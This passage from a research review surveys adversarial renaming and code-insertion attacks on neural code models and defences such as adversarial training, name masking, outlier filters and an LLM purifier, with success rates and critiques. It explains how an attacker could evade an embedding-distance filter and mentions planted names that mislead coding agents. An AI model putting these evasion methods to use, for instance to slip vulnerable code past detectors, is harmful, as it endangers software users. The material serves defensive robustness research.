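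This can take many runs of the model. For a function with five variables, 20 occurrences in total and 30 candidate names per variable, measuring importance takes 21 runs, the greedy search takes up to 150, and the genetic search takes up to 1,600. DAMP's search on code2vec tested at most six names and computed three gradients.

ALERT uses only the victim's outputs, but it takes its substitute names from the same pretrained model from which the victim was built, so an attacker would have to know or guess which model that was. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, ALERT succeeded on 53.6 per cent of the functions the model had classified correctly, and its greedy search alone succeeded on 49.4 per cent. Before the attack, the model classified only 64 per cent of functions correctly.

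### Replacing the most sensitive tokens

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) attacks models that translate, repair or summarise code. It masks each token in turn and measures how far the scores (logits) for the correct output fall. It then replaces the tokens that caused the largest falls with suggestions from CodeBERT. A replacement must be of the same kind as the original, such as a keyword for a keyword, and may contain at most one operator more or fewer. The attack can also insert, delete or replace just an operator, and may change up to 40 per cent of the tokens.

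CodeAttack needs the model's output scores but no gradients, and it uses few queries. Against models that translate C# into Java, it succeeded in 89 to 98 per cent of cases with an average of 21 to 37 queries. Against models that summarise PHP code, it needed 183 to 315 queries and succeeded in 83 to 88 per cent of cases.

These rates are not comparable with those for renaming, because the edits can change what the program does. Three human checkers judged only 60 per cent of the edited Java samples to be syntactically correct, 70 per cent of the C# samples and 76 per cent of the Python ones. Even a syntactically correct edit may turn a plus into a minus, and a faithful translation should then change too. Jha and Reddy compare the output with the translation of the original code, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced correct translations of the edited code.

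### Changing the structure as well

GraphCodeAttack, introduced by Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023), adds code instead of renaming variables. It searches a collection of programs for syntax-tree fragments that are common under one predicted label and rare under another. It inserts these fragments where they never run, for example behind the condition `false && (...)`, and a separate language model fills in the names and operators. To choose where to insert a fragment, the attack removes each statement in turn and measures how the victim model's confidence changes.

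Nguyen and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries and 100 seconds per program. They attacked the models published by Yang and colleagues, so the table can include the ALERT paper's result for MHM when limited to ALERT's natural names. GraphCodeBERT resembles CodeBERT but also learns how data flows between variables.

| Attack | Author, CodeBERT | Author, GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability, CodeBERT | Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | Clones, CodeBERT | Clones, GraphCodeBERT |
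|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeAttack | 61.2 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 40.1 | 5.3 |
| CARROT, random renaming | 48.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| ALERT | 33.7 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 76.9 | 27.3 | 8.0 |
| MHM with ALERT's names | 19.3 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 55.2 | 20.1 | 3.4 |

*Attack success rate in per cent. The tasks are identifying a program's author, predicting vulnerabilities and deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing.*

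GraphCodeAttack beats CARROT and ALERT by about 14 percentage points on average, which the paper reports as relative gains of 30 and 33 per cent, but it adds a lot of code to do so. In vulnerability prediction on CodeBERT, the inserted code averaged 57 per cent of the original function's length, while ALERT changed about 13 per cent of the tokens.

ITGen, from 2025, only renames identifiers and tries to use fewer queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a lightweight statistical model to the results so far to choose the next attempt. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, from September 2026, compares ITGen with a new attack called Strike. In Strike, a language model adds lines that have no effect, then rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders independent statements. The attack keeps the most damaging version and finishes with a greedy search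 over names.

On clone detection, Strike succeeded in an average of 35.5 per cent of cases across CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, compared with 20.7 per cent for ITGen, though ITGen needed fewer queries. Strike's average success rates were 98.5 per cent on vulnerability detection and 73.5 per cent on code summarisation. On CodeBERT, it used about 906 queries per program for clone detection, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarisation, plus around four or five requests to the language model that rewrites the code.

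The figure for summaries may overstate the model's failures, because an attack counts as successful whenever the new summary shares no sequence of four words with the reference, even if it is correct but worded differently.

The Strike paper lists Juliet, a suite of test programs with known flaws, as the source of the functions in its vulnerability experiment. The team also ran edited programs to check their behaviour, and over 98 per cent of those it could check passed. But the sizes of the training and test sets, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76 per cent, exactly match those that Yang and colleagues report for functions from two real projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. Without an explanation for the match, it is unclear which functions these results describe.

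Strike still depends mostly on renaming. Its average success rate on CodeBERT fell from 77.0 per cent to 63.0 per cent without the structural edits, and to 28.9 per cent without the renaming.

### What the gradient buys

The gradient helps most when an attacker can make only a few attempts. Given the same number of tries, DAMP fooled GGNN about eleven times as often as random letters did. Optimised strings in comments also worked far better than random ones against a vulnerability detector.

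The advantage of using gradients is less certain when an attack gets hundreds or thousands of tries. CARROT has both random and gradient-guided versions, and Nguyen and colleagues describe random renaming as its top performer against transformers, the type of network that includes CodeBERT. It is unclear whether they are ranking all the versions or only those that work without gradients. If they are ranking all of them, feedback from repeated runs can make up for the missing gradient on these models. A fair test would give both kinds of attack the same computing time on the same programs.

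The number of tries also helps explain an apparent conflict between two earlier results. Yefet and colleagues used random names to fool code2vec on about two thirds of programs, but random edits never fooled the seq2seq model that Srikant and colleagues attacked. Yefet and colleagues had several tries per program and needed only one to work, while Srikant and colleagues appear to have tried just one random set of edits per function.

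The seq2seq model also seems less sensitive to a single random name than code2vec, and counting wrong output tokens instead of programs lowers the rate further.

These differences can explain a low rate, but not a rate of exactly zero. MHM's results on the LSTM show that random names can fool networks that read code token by token, so the zero is poor evidence that random renaming is harmless.

### How natural the names look

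A name such as `scsqbhj` is valid, but a reviewer would probably question it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7 per cent of patches were rejected because they had bad names or broke coding conventions.

In a test of how natural ALERT's names look, four experienced programmers rated edited versions of 100 short C functions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which attack had produced each version. ALERT averaged 3.95. The ALERT paper gives the original MHM's average as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another, both far below ALERT's. MHM scored almost as well as ALERT when it used ALERT's list of names, so the difference in ratings comes from the list rather than the search.

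The raters judged whether a name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". These are separate questions, because `queue` is a natural variable name but doesn't mean quite the same as `buffer`. The study also highlighted the changed names, so it can't show how often a reviewer would overlook them in ordinary work.

Later ratings of naturalness disagree. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), 15 participants found ALERT's examples about as natural as those from CODA, an attack that edits both structure and names. The 12 raters in the Strike study gave CODA lower scores than the other attacks. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) used GPT-4 as the judge and concluded that examples from ALERT, MHM and two other attacks look unnatural.

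Code that people can understand can still be invalid. People rated CodeAttack's samples 4.14 out of 5 for how well they could understand them, but many of the samples it produced had syntax errors.

Measuring how much the naturalness constraint lowers an attack's success rate would require running the same search with and without it. Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't do this, because both MHM and ALERT use natural names in it. The table above allows a rough estimate. Random renaming with any name succeeded 44 per cent of the time on average, MHM with natural names 28 per cent, and ALERT, which combines natural names with a better search, 44 per cent. The constraint may therefore reduce a simple search's successes by about a third, and a better search can make up the difference. But the two random searches, random renaming and MHM, are not identical, and MHM did better on clone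 detection with CodeBERT.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) also finds a trade-off between success and naturalness. In its tests, ALERT averaged only a 20.3 per cent success rate across three tasks. In code search, by contrast, a filter for naming style barely weakened the attack and made it much more effective against a language model that read the code.

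### Whether names should count

Suppose a function named `totalPrice` adds up a list called `prices`. If someone renames the list to `weights`, `totalWeight` becomes the better name for the function, although the program still computes the same thing. A model that changes its prediction from `totalPrice` to `totalWeight` is responding correctly to the code, but an attack study would count the change as an error.

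Names carry information that the rest of a program often lacks. Jha and Reddy cite an eye-tracking study in which programmers summarising code concentrated on function calls and on words that reveal the code's purpose, and skimmed over loops. A model that learns to rely on the same cues is more accurate on ordinary code, where names mostly describe what the code does.

Zhang and colleagues take the stricter view. One of the programs they attacked has a variable called `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number" written in Latin letters. The name is a useful clue to what the program does, but the clue is lost once an attacker renames the variable to `maxindex`. They call such clues "non-robust" and argue that a robust classifier should not base its predictions on them.

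That is right for vulnerability detection. A buffer overflow is just as dangerous whatever the buffer is called, and an attacker can easily invent a reassuring name. A scanner may reasonably use names to prioritise what it checks, but a name should never be a reason to pass the code. The same goes for clone detection and for classifying programs by the problem they solve, because the right answer in both tasks depends on behaviour.

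It's a little less clear whether names should matter in code search. Somebody who copies the top result needs it to do what they searched for, so a false name shouldn't raise its ranking. But a programmer looking for a half-remembered function may well want names to affect the ranking.

The objection is much stronger for method naming and code summarization, because a name may be the only clue to whether a list of numbers holds prices or weights. It also applies to identifying a program's author, because naming is part of a programmer's style. Changing the names destroys real evidence and might fool a human expert too. Code completion falls in between, because the model has to follow the developer's names to write code that fits, but it shouldn't leave out a security check just because a variable's name suggests that its contents are safe.

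Even where names should affect the prediction, the objection doesn't excuse every mistake. "Contains" is a bad name for a bubble sort, whatever its array is called. Lost information also can't explain most of DAMP's success on GGNN, because random letters erase the old name just as thoroughly but rarely fooled the network.

A model's failures on ALERT's best-rated examples are even harder to excuse. If programmers agree that a new name fits the code and keeps the old meaning, neither the program's behaviour nor the information in its names has changed, so the model's answer should not change either.

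## Adversarial training on perturbed programs

Adversarial training can teach a model to keep its answer when names in a program are changed. It adds altered programs to the training data, each labeled with the correct answer for the original. The procedure searches for edits that the current model handles badly instead of choosing them at random.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the N training programs. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, replaced each program's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause:

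$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{q\in Q^k} J(\theta,q(x_i),y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, where Q^k is again the set of all sequences of k transformations. The outer minimum is the developer's problem. For one program, a training step goes like this:

1. Take the program x and its right answer y.
2. Search for a variant x′ that has a high loss under the current weights.
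3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the weights, treating x′ as fixed text.
4. Move the weights a little way against that gradient.

Suppose the loss for the function `total` is 0.2 as written, 0.9 after a renaming, 1.3 with a dead branch and 2.1 with a print statement. The search picks the print statement, and a few updates on that variant lower its loss to 1.2. If the other losses haven't changed, the dead branch now has the highest loss, so the next step trains on it instead. The search therefore has to continue throughout training.

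Step 3 can treat x′ as fixed even though the worst variant depends on the weights. As long as the print statement is clearly the worst variant, a tiny change in the weights leaves it the worst, so the slope of the maximum equals the slope of the loss at that variant.

This argument holds only if the search finds the true maximum, which no practical search guarantees. If the search never finds a variant with a loss of 5, training lowers that loss only by luck. A model trained this way is robust, at best, to the edits that the search could find.

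Data augmentation, a simpler alternative to adversarial training, adds randomly altered programs to the training set and minimises the average loss. If ten names out of 10,000 fool the model, a random renaming picks one of them once in 1,000 draws on average, so training rarely corrects the problem. An attack that follows the gradient will find those names far more often.

### Sketches made before training

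For images, step 2 is easy to build into training, because the attack changes the same pixels that the network reads. For code, a transformation such as wrapping code in try/catch edits a syntax tree, but the seq2seq network reads a sequence of word fragments, and code2seq reads a sample of paths through the tree. An exact version of the training step would have to parse each program, edit its tree with an external tool and convert the result back into tokens or paths every time the program came up in training.

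Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided this by applying the transformations once, before training, and storing the resulting sketches with their holes unfilled. In the published code for *Semantic Robustness of Models on Source Code*, each training entry consists of a program, its correct name and a set of transformed variants. During training, only the tokens in the holes change, and swapping one vocabulary entry for another requires no parser.

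The method works because there are few sketches when k = 1. With eight transformations and 150,000 training programs, the software stores at most 1.2 million variants, one per transformation for each program. With k = 5, each program has 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of transformations, which makes almost 5 billion variants in all.

Two shortcuts make the search weaker than the formula suggests. First, the procedure picks the worst transformation for a whole batch of programs rather than for each program. Suppose a print statement gives losses of 3.0 and 0.5 on two programs, while a dead branch gives 1.0 and 2.0. Training uses the print statement for both because its total loss is higher, although the dead branch raises the loss more on the second program. Second, Ramakrishnan and colleagues updated the gradient-chosen tokens only at intervals, so some had been chosen using slightly older weights.

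### Training code2vec against DAMP

Yefet and colleagues used a simpler version for code2vec. Each training program counted twice, once as written and once after a single step of their non-targeted attack, and training minimised the sum of the two losses:

$$J(\theta,x,y)+J(\theta,x',y)$$

They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the network as usual and then for one pass over altered versions of all the programs, without the originals.

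| Training | F1, no attack | Renaming, any wrong answer | Renaming, target `run` | Unused variable, any wrong answer | Unused variable, target `run` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 6.0 | 51.5 | 21.8 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6 | 68.9 | 31.1 | 56.6 |

*The last four columns give robustness in per cent.*

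Adversarial training cut the success rate of non-targeted renaming from 94 to 31 per cent. For targeted renaming, the average success rate across the ten target method names fell from 39 to 7 per cent, but the protection varied by target. Robustness for the target `clear` rose only from 82.8 to 85.1 per cent, and attacks targeting `init` still succeeded on 22 per cent of the methods.

The near-perfect figures for unused variables are a little surprising, because the training examples apparently came from the renaming attack. An unused variable has less influence on code2vec to begin with, so a network that relies less on any single name may be almost unaffected by it.

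At 68.8 per cent robustness, an attacker who can test at most six names can still fool the network on nearly a third of the methods. DAMP's search had this limit both before and after the training, and a longer search would presumably succeed more often against the trained network too.

Fine-tuning lowered code2vec's F1 by 15 points and left the model almost as easy to fool by renaming as before. Yefet and colleagues call these poor results surprising. When the attack inserted an unused variable to make the model predict `run`, the fine-tuned network was even easier to steer than the original.

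The fine-tuning probably failed for two reasons. It left out the original programs, so nothing stopped the network from getting worse at them. It also made only a single pass, which gave the search little chance to find new names that fool the network after it had learned to resist the first ones. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and it doesn't show that longer fine-tuning on mixed data would fail.

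### Random and gradient-chosen tokens

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained seq2seq and code2seq on four data sets, two in Java and two in Python, with 150,000 functions from each. They compared four kinds of training:

- **Ordinary:** only the original programs.
- **Augmented:** the originals plus one set of randomly transformed copies with random tokens in the holes, made before training.
- **Adversarial, random tokens:** training picks the transformation with the highest loss, but fills its hole at random.
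- **Adversarial, gradient tokens:** training picks the transformation with the highest loss and fills its hole by gradient.

The table gives F1 under an attack that makes one edit and chooses the token by gradient. Henkel's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Code and Non-Code Artifacts* (2022), has a chapter on the same study and gives the same scores.

| Model and training | code2seq's Java set | CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | Py150 |
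|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, ordinary | 23.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| seq2seq, augmented | 27.8 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| seq2seq, adversarial, random tokens | 27.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| seq2seq, adversarial, gradient tokens | 32.0 | 32.8 | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, ordinary | 24.6 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 23.7 |
| code2seq, augmented | 23.4 | 19.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| code2seq, adversarial, random tokens | 28.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
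| code2seq, adversarial, gradient tokens | 31.6 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 29.5 |

*F1 under attack.*

Gradient-chosen tokens gave the best result in every column. On seq2seq, F1 under attack rose by an average of 3.9 points across the four data sets with augmentation, 10.5 with random tokens and 13.9 with gradient-chosen tokens, so random tokens provided about three quarters of the benefit. On code2seq, the average changes were −0.2, 3.0 and 5.9, so random tokens provided about half.

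The name "random" is slightly misleading, because this training still uses the loss to choose the kind of edit. It differs from augmentation mainly in that choice and in drawing on several stored variants instead of a single copy. For seq2seq, choosing the worst kind of edit evidently matters more than choosing the worst token to put in it.

This is convenient for a developer because comparing stored variants takes only forward passes, whereas computing the gradient with respect to the input requires changes to the training software.

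Henkel concludes that both forms of adversarial training beat augmentation. The table has one exception, on code2seq's Java set, where seq2seq scored 27.8 with augmentation and 27.5 with random tokens, but the difference is too small to mean much. The thesis mentions "over 32" trained models, and the table alone requires 32, so most scores probably come from a single training run.

### Why code2seq gained less

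Code2seq did better under attack than seq2seq on all four data sets before adversarial training, but worse on all four afterwards. The reversal was largest on CodeSearchNet Python, where seq2seq's score rose from 16.2 to 32.2 and code2seq's only from 21.0 to 23.8.

Henkel had expected code2seq to do better on every task, because its designers built it specifically for code, and offers no explanation for the reversal. An inserted statement may change more of code2seq's input than of seq2seq's. A new print statement adds a few tokens to the sequence seq2seq takes as input, but it creates many new paths between itself and the rest of the function, and these can displace other paths from the sample given to code2seq. The attacks on the ordinary models provide some support for this. A print statement with an optimised string lowered code2seq's F1 by 10.2 points on one Java set, against 6.1 for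 seq2seq. However, inserting a statement of dead code doesn't fit the pattern, since it lowered code2seq's F1 by only 2.9 points and seq2seq's by 7.7.

The result is some evidence that a model is not easier to make robust just because it reads the program's structure. Structure helped the graph networks resist DAMP, but code2seq's paths did little to help it learn from adversarial examples.

### Training with one edit, attacking with five

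Training with five edits per program (k = 5) would require storing far too many sketches, so it matters whether training with single edits (k = 1) is enough. Henkel reports that five gradient-guided edits lowered seq2seq's F1 by an average of 21.3 points after ordinary training and 9.4 points after adversarial training with single edits. For code2seq, the average drops were 24.1 and 16.7 points.

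Henkel says the trained models retain 56 and 31 per cent more of their original performance. These percentages are actually the reductions in performance losses, from 21.3 to 9.4 (56 per cent) and from 24.1 to 16.7 (31 per cent).

The five edits come from the same eight transformations used in training. A model that has learned to cope with a print statement and with a dead branch will probably cope better with both together. The experiment doesn't test whether it would cope with an edit outside the list, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, lists poor generalisation to new kinds of attack as one of the main risks of this defence.

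### Training against edits in chosen places

Training against a stronger attack should make a model more robust than training against a weaker one. Srikant and colleagues tested this on seq2seq with Python functions and k = 1. They trained one network against the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which picks the places to change at random, and another against their own strongest attack, which alternates between optimising the places and the tokens on a smoothed loss. They then ran three attacks on each network.

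| Training | Earlier attack | Alternating | Alternating, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Against the earlier attack | 18.0 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Against alternating, smoothed | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.8 |

*Attack success rate in per cent of output tokens.*

Training against the strongest attack gave the lowest attack success rates in every column. The extra protection also works against the weaker attacks, so it isn't limited to the attack used in training.

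Oddly, in the middle row, training against the earlier attack lowered that attack's success rate by only 1.9 points but lowered the strongest attack's by 11.1. Careful optimisation raised an attacker's success rate by about 10 points before training and by about 1 point afterwards. Perhaps the model learned to resist most of the names that only a good search could find, but still made errors that almost any attack would trigger.

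The 1.9 points are also hard to reconcile with the previous experiment, where the same kind of training on the same collection of Python code raised F1 under attack from 22.0 to 37.1. The measures explain part of the difference. Ordinary seq2seq had an F1 of 34.3 on this data before any attack, so the attack lowered it by 12.3 points. A perfect defence could have restored only those 12.3 points, so at least 2.8 of the 15.1 points gained must come from the model getting better at naming functions in general.

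F1 under attack therefore depends on both robustness and ordinary accuracy. Srikant and colleagues' success rate comes closer to measuring robustness alone, because it counts only words that the model gets right without the edit. But they don't report the trained networks' F1 on unaltered programs, so their table doesn't show whether the networks lost accuracy as they became more robust.

### Accuracy on unaltered programs

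Adversarial training seems to have lowered code2vec's accuracy on ordinary code and raised seq2seq's. F1 fell by 5 points for code2vec, as shown in the first table. The gain for seq2seq follows from the Py150 scores, because the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack (37.1) than the ordinary one without attack (34.3).

Part of this contradiction comes from the choice of test programs. Yefet and colleagues tested only methods that the original code2vec had named correctly. The original therefore scores 100 on them, and no other network can score higher. This choice also excluded any methods that the original had misnamed and adversarial training corrected. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored their models on the whole test set, where adversarial training could raise or lower the score.

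The filter probably accounts for only part of the drop on these methods. Yefet and colleagues also retrained code2vec without a defence but with a vocabulary of 100,000 names, and that network scored 99.0 on the same methods. Retraining alone therefore seems to explain about 1 of the 5 points lost. The rest looks like a real loss on methods that the original could name, mostly because the adversarially trained network left out correct words, since its precision was 98.1 per cent and its recall 93.0 per cent.

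One would expect some loss of accuracy in method naming, because training on renamed variables teaches the network to give less weight to variable names, which are usually a reliable clue.

It is less certain why seq2seq improved. The most natural guess is that the altered programs served as extra training data. The seq2seq networks were each trained on 150,000 functions, while code2vec had 16 million methods. A network trained on little data can learn accidental associations, such as between one variable name and one function name, and training on variants with different tokens would break those associations.

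Tests on unfamiliar code fit this guess. Henkel ran each model on unaltered functions from the other data set in the same language, which came from different sources. Adversarial training raised seq2seq's F1 in all four tests, by 2.6 to 12.0 points. It raised code2seq's F1 in three tests, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, and lowered it by 0.1 in the fourth.

There is also some evidence against it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had cut their data sets from about 500,000 functions to 150,000 each, and Henkel writes that this had little effect on the models' performance. If more than three times as many real functions hardly helped, it isn't obvious why altered copies of the same functions should. The networks may learn from the copies which differences to ignore, which they wouldn't learn from additional functions. Or they may have benefited from more training. Scoring the adversarially trained code2vec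 on its full test set, and training it once on 150,000 methods, would largely settle the question.

Henkel trained seq2seq on Python and tested it on Java, and vice versa. Adversarial training raised F1 by an average of 4 points from Python to Java and lowered it by an average of 3 from Java to Python. Models trained on CodeSearchNet Java lost 5.8 points on one Python set and 9.3 on the other, while models trained on the other Java set improved slightly on both. The average drop may therefore be due to one data set, or even one unlucky training run, rather than the direction of transfer.

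### What the training costs

Adversarial training made code2vec's training about three times slower. This is roughly as expected, since the method needs one forward and backward pass to find the new name, another for the loss on the original program and a third for the loss on the altered one. The trained network is no larger or slower than one trained normally.

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mostly on how extensive the attack search is. A full DAMP search takes up to a few seconds. Even at one second per method, a pass through 16 million methods would take about six months on one machine, so a single gradient step is the realistic choice. Srikant and colleagues recommend training with one to three rounds of their strongest attack. Each round has two updates, and each update averages over ten shifted copies, so the attack requires 20 to 60 gradients per program.

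None of these three experiments trained a model close to the size of current language models. Henkel's evaluations took hundreds of hours on GPUs, for networks that were small even in 2020. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) calls adversarial training impractical for large models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, because it takes a lot of compute and needs full access to the weights. Access is a weak objection for these two models, whose developers have published the weights, but it does rule out the defence for users of closed models.

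The computing time is a better argument. TPIA, the attack that plants a chosen line in a completion, needed two to three hours to compute one string for a model with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Running that search for 1,000 training programs would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours on a graphics card, and the strings would be out of date once the weights had changed much. A developer of such a model would need a much faster search. The results for seq2seq suggest trying stored variants with random tokens first, although nobody has shown that this shortcut works on a model thousands of times larger.

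## Defences that hide names, filter them or let the model abstain

Adversarial training leaves every variable name in the model's input and tries to make the model react to it less. A developer can also limit what a name can reach, for example by removing it before the model reads the code. Yefet and colleagues tested several defences of this kind on code2vec:

| Defence | F1, no attack | Renaming, any wrong answer | Renaming, target `run` | Unused variable, any wrong answer | Unused variable, target `run` |
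|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 51.5 | 21.8 | 77.6 |
| Names hidden at test time only | 80.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names hidden in training too | 90.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6 | 45.8 | 31.1 | 94.6 |
| Outlier filter | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.8 |

*The last four columns give robustness in per cent. F1 covers only methods that the undefended network named correctly.*

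### Hiding every variable name

The simplest defence replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol. If m is this masking step and x′ is program x with its variables renamed, then m(x′) = m(x). The model gets the same input and gives the same answer, so renaming variables fails even for an attacker who has all the weights and knows about the defence.

This argument doesn't fully cover unused variables, because a new declaration adds paths to code2vec's input whatever its name is. The attacker loses only the choice of name, but that was enough to stop every attack in the tests.

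Hiding variable names only at test time lowers code2vec's F1 by 20 points, because the model learned to rely on them. A network trained without variable names learns to use other clues, such as types and the names of called methods, and its F1 drops by only about 10 points. Attackers can still exploit those other clues, since masking variables does not remove a misleading string or comment.

Replacing every variable name with the same symbol also hides which occurrences refer to the same variable. Numbered labels such as `VAR0` and `VAR1`, assigned in order of appearance, would keep that information and be just as immune to renaming. Such labels barely lowered the balanced accuracy of the vulnerability detectors that Li and colleagues tested.

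*CLARC* (2026), a benchmark of C and C++ code search, found that every model it tested did substantially worse when neutral or random names replaced the identifiers. The drop was greatest for complex code. Among the open models, OASIS, which was trained for robustness, lost the least. The models had all learned from code with ordinary names, so these results correspond to hiding names only at test time. Training without names might recover part of the loss, as it did for code2vec.

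Hiding names could also protect coding agents from files with planted names. If a tool replaced names with neutral ones chosen only by position, the poisoned file and the original would become identical. NameTrap's success rate should then fall to near the 6.6 per cent that Chang and colleagues measured for neutral names. A developer would still want readable code, so the tool would have to restore the original names after the agent finished.

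### A smaller vocabulary

Yefet and colleagues also tried limiting code2vec's vocabulary, so that rare names become "unknown" and only frequent ones keep their own embeddings. They expected the embeddings of frequent names to be more stable because those names appear more often in training.

With 10,000 names, the network lost more than 7 points of F1 and was almost as easy to fool by renaming as before. Renaming attacks aimed at `run` became slightly easier. An attacker needs only one name that works and still has 10,000 to choose from. The clearest improvement was against attacks that add an unused variable and aim at `run`, where robustness rose from 77.6 to 94.6 per cent, but the attacker can rename an existing variable instead.

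### Filtering out the odd name

An outlier filter hides a name only if it doesn't seem to belong with the others. Let S be the set of identifiers and literals in a method and e_s the embedding of s. For each variable z, the filter computes

$$d(z)=\Big\|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S,\;s\neq z} e_s\;-\;e_z\Big\|_2$$

This is roughly the distance between the variable's embedding and the average of the others. (The printed formula leaves z out of the sum but still counts it in |S|, which makes little difference when a method has many names.) The filter picks the variable with the largest distance and replaces it with "unknown" if that distance exceeds a threshold σ.

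In the earlier invented example, suppose the other names in the sorting method average (0.8, 0.2). The original name `array`, at (1, 0), is 0.28 from that average, while `ttypes`, at (−0.5, 1), is 1.53 from it. With σ = 1.2, the filter would leave `array` alone and hide `ttypes`.

For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues chose a threshold of σ = 2.7 using a separate set of programs. A lower threshold hides more names, which gives more protection but reduces accuracy, while a very high one has no effect. At 2.7, the filter lowered F1 by about 2 points and raised robustness to non-targeted renaming from 6.0 to 74.4 per cent, without retraining.

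The filter cut the average success rate of targeted renaming across the ten target method names from 39 to about 10 per cent. It stopped nearly every attack aimed at `mergeFrom`, which had been the easiest target, but raised robustness for `load` only from 55.7 to 60.3 per cent. Many of the names that make code2vec predict "load" evidently have embeddings close to those of ordinary names in the same method.

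*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) uses the same idea and tries to detect altered programs from their embeddings. Its examples include the unused variable `introsorter`.

### If the attacker knows about the filter

Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to code2vec but not to the filter. Adversarial training changes the network's weights, so an attacker who has the weights has the whole defence. This makes the filter's 74.4 per cent hard to compare with the 68.8 per cent for adversarial training.

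An informed attacker could add the distance to the objective. For a wanted answer t and a new name v′, the attacker would minimise

$$J(\theta,x_{v\to v'},t)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(v')-\sigma\big)$$

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. In practice it's even simpler. The distance depends only on the embeddings, so the attacker can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the network, and cross out every name beyond the threshold before DAMP draws up its shortlist. In the invented example this removes `ttypes` but leaves `items`, whose distance is 0. The estimated change in the loss shrinks from −2.4 to −0.4, so the filter makes the attack weaker but doesn't rule it out. With a real vocabulary there would be far more names to choose from.

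An attacker could also get past the filter without any optimisation. The filter hides at most one variable, so the attacker could rename `array` to `ttypes` and declare an unused variable with an even more distant name. The filter would then hide the unused variable and leave `ttypes` in place. Hiding every variable beyond the threshold would prevent this, presumably with some further loss of accuracy. Yefet and colleagues tested neither attack, so 74.4 per cent is best read as protection against an attacker who doesn't know that the filter exists.

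### Replacing suspicious names with a language model

EP-Shield, the defence in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, uses a language model to judge whether names look natural and to replace those that don't. In one example, a function called `float4` builds a floating-point number from four bytes. An attack renamed it `F256`, and the victim model then described the code as calculating "the F256 value of two bits". After EP-Shield changed the name to `calculateFloat`, the description was "Calculate a float from four bytes".

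To build EP-Shield, the team collected more than 50,000 successful attacks on three models. GPT-4 scored each altered program for naturalness from 1 to 5 and suggested better names. The team kept the roughly 46,000 suggestions that restored the attacked model's correct answer, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on half of them and tested on the other half.

| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 | EP-Shield | Clean code flagged |
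|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 6.1 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 3.9 |
| Code summarisation | 74.7 | 92.0 | 91.1 | 9.5 |

*Per cent. The first three columns give the share of attacks on CodeBERT that the defence undid. The last gives the share of unaltered programs with a naturalness score of 2 or lower.*

These results are very good, but they don't describe a system that repairs only the programs it flags. For code summarisation on CodeBERT, GPT-4 scored 24 per cent of ALERT's examples above 2, and 43 per cent of those from Beam-Attack, another renaming attack. A filter that flags scores of 2 or lower would miss these examples. Yet EP-Shield undid 91 per cent of the ALERT attacks and 88 per cent of the Beam-Attack ones, so it must have rewritten many programs that such a filter would have passed. A developer could have EP-Shield rewrite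 every program, but the team doesn't report the victim models' accuracy on clean code after rewriting.

Overlap between the training and test data may also have helped the purifier. Four attacks on three models can produce up to twelve versions of one function, and the paper doesn't say whether versions of the same function could be in both halves. If they could, EP-Shield may have learned some of the original names during training.

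Tests on unfamiliar attacks and tasks are therefore more informative. EP-Shield undid 87 to 99.5 per cent of the successful attacks on vulnerability detectors by RNNS, an attack it had not been trained on. It undid only 69 to 77 per cent on a new data set for a new task, identifying a program's author. Some loss is expected on this task because replacing names also erases part of the author's style. Adversarial fine-tuning did worse in both tests.

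All the attacks in these tests targeted undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence would run each candidate through the purifier before querying the victim model. That would take a lot of computation, because ALERT makes more than 2,000 queries per example on clone detection. The team estimates that this many GPT-4 calls would cost about 18 dollars. EP-Shield needs much less computation, which helps the defender but would equally help an attacker who had a copy.

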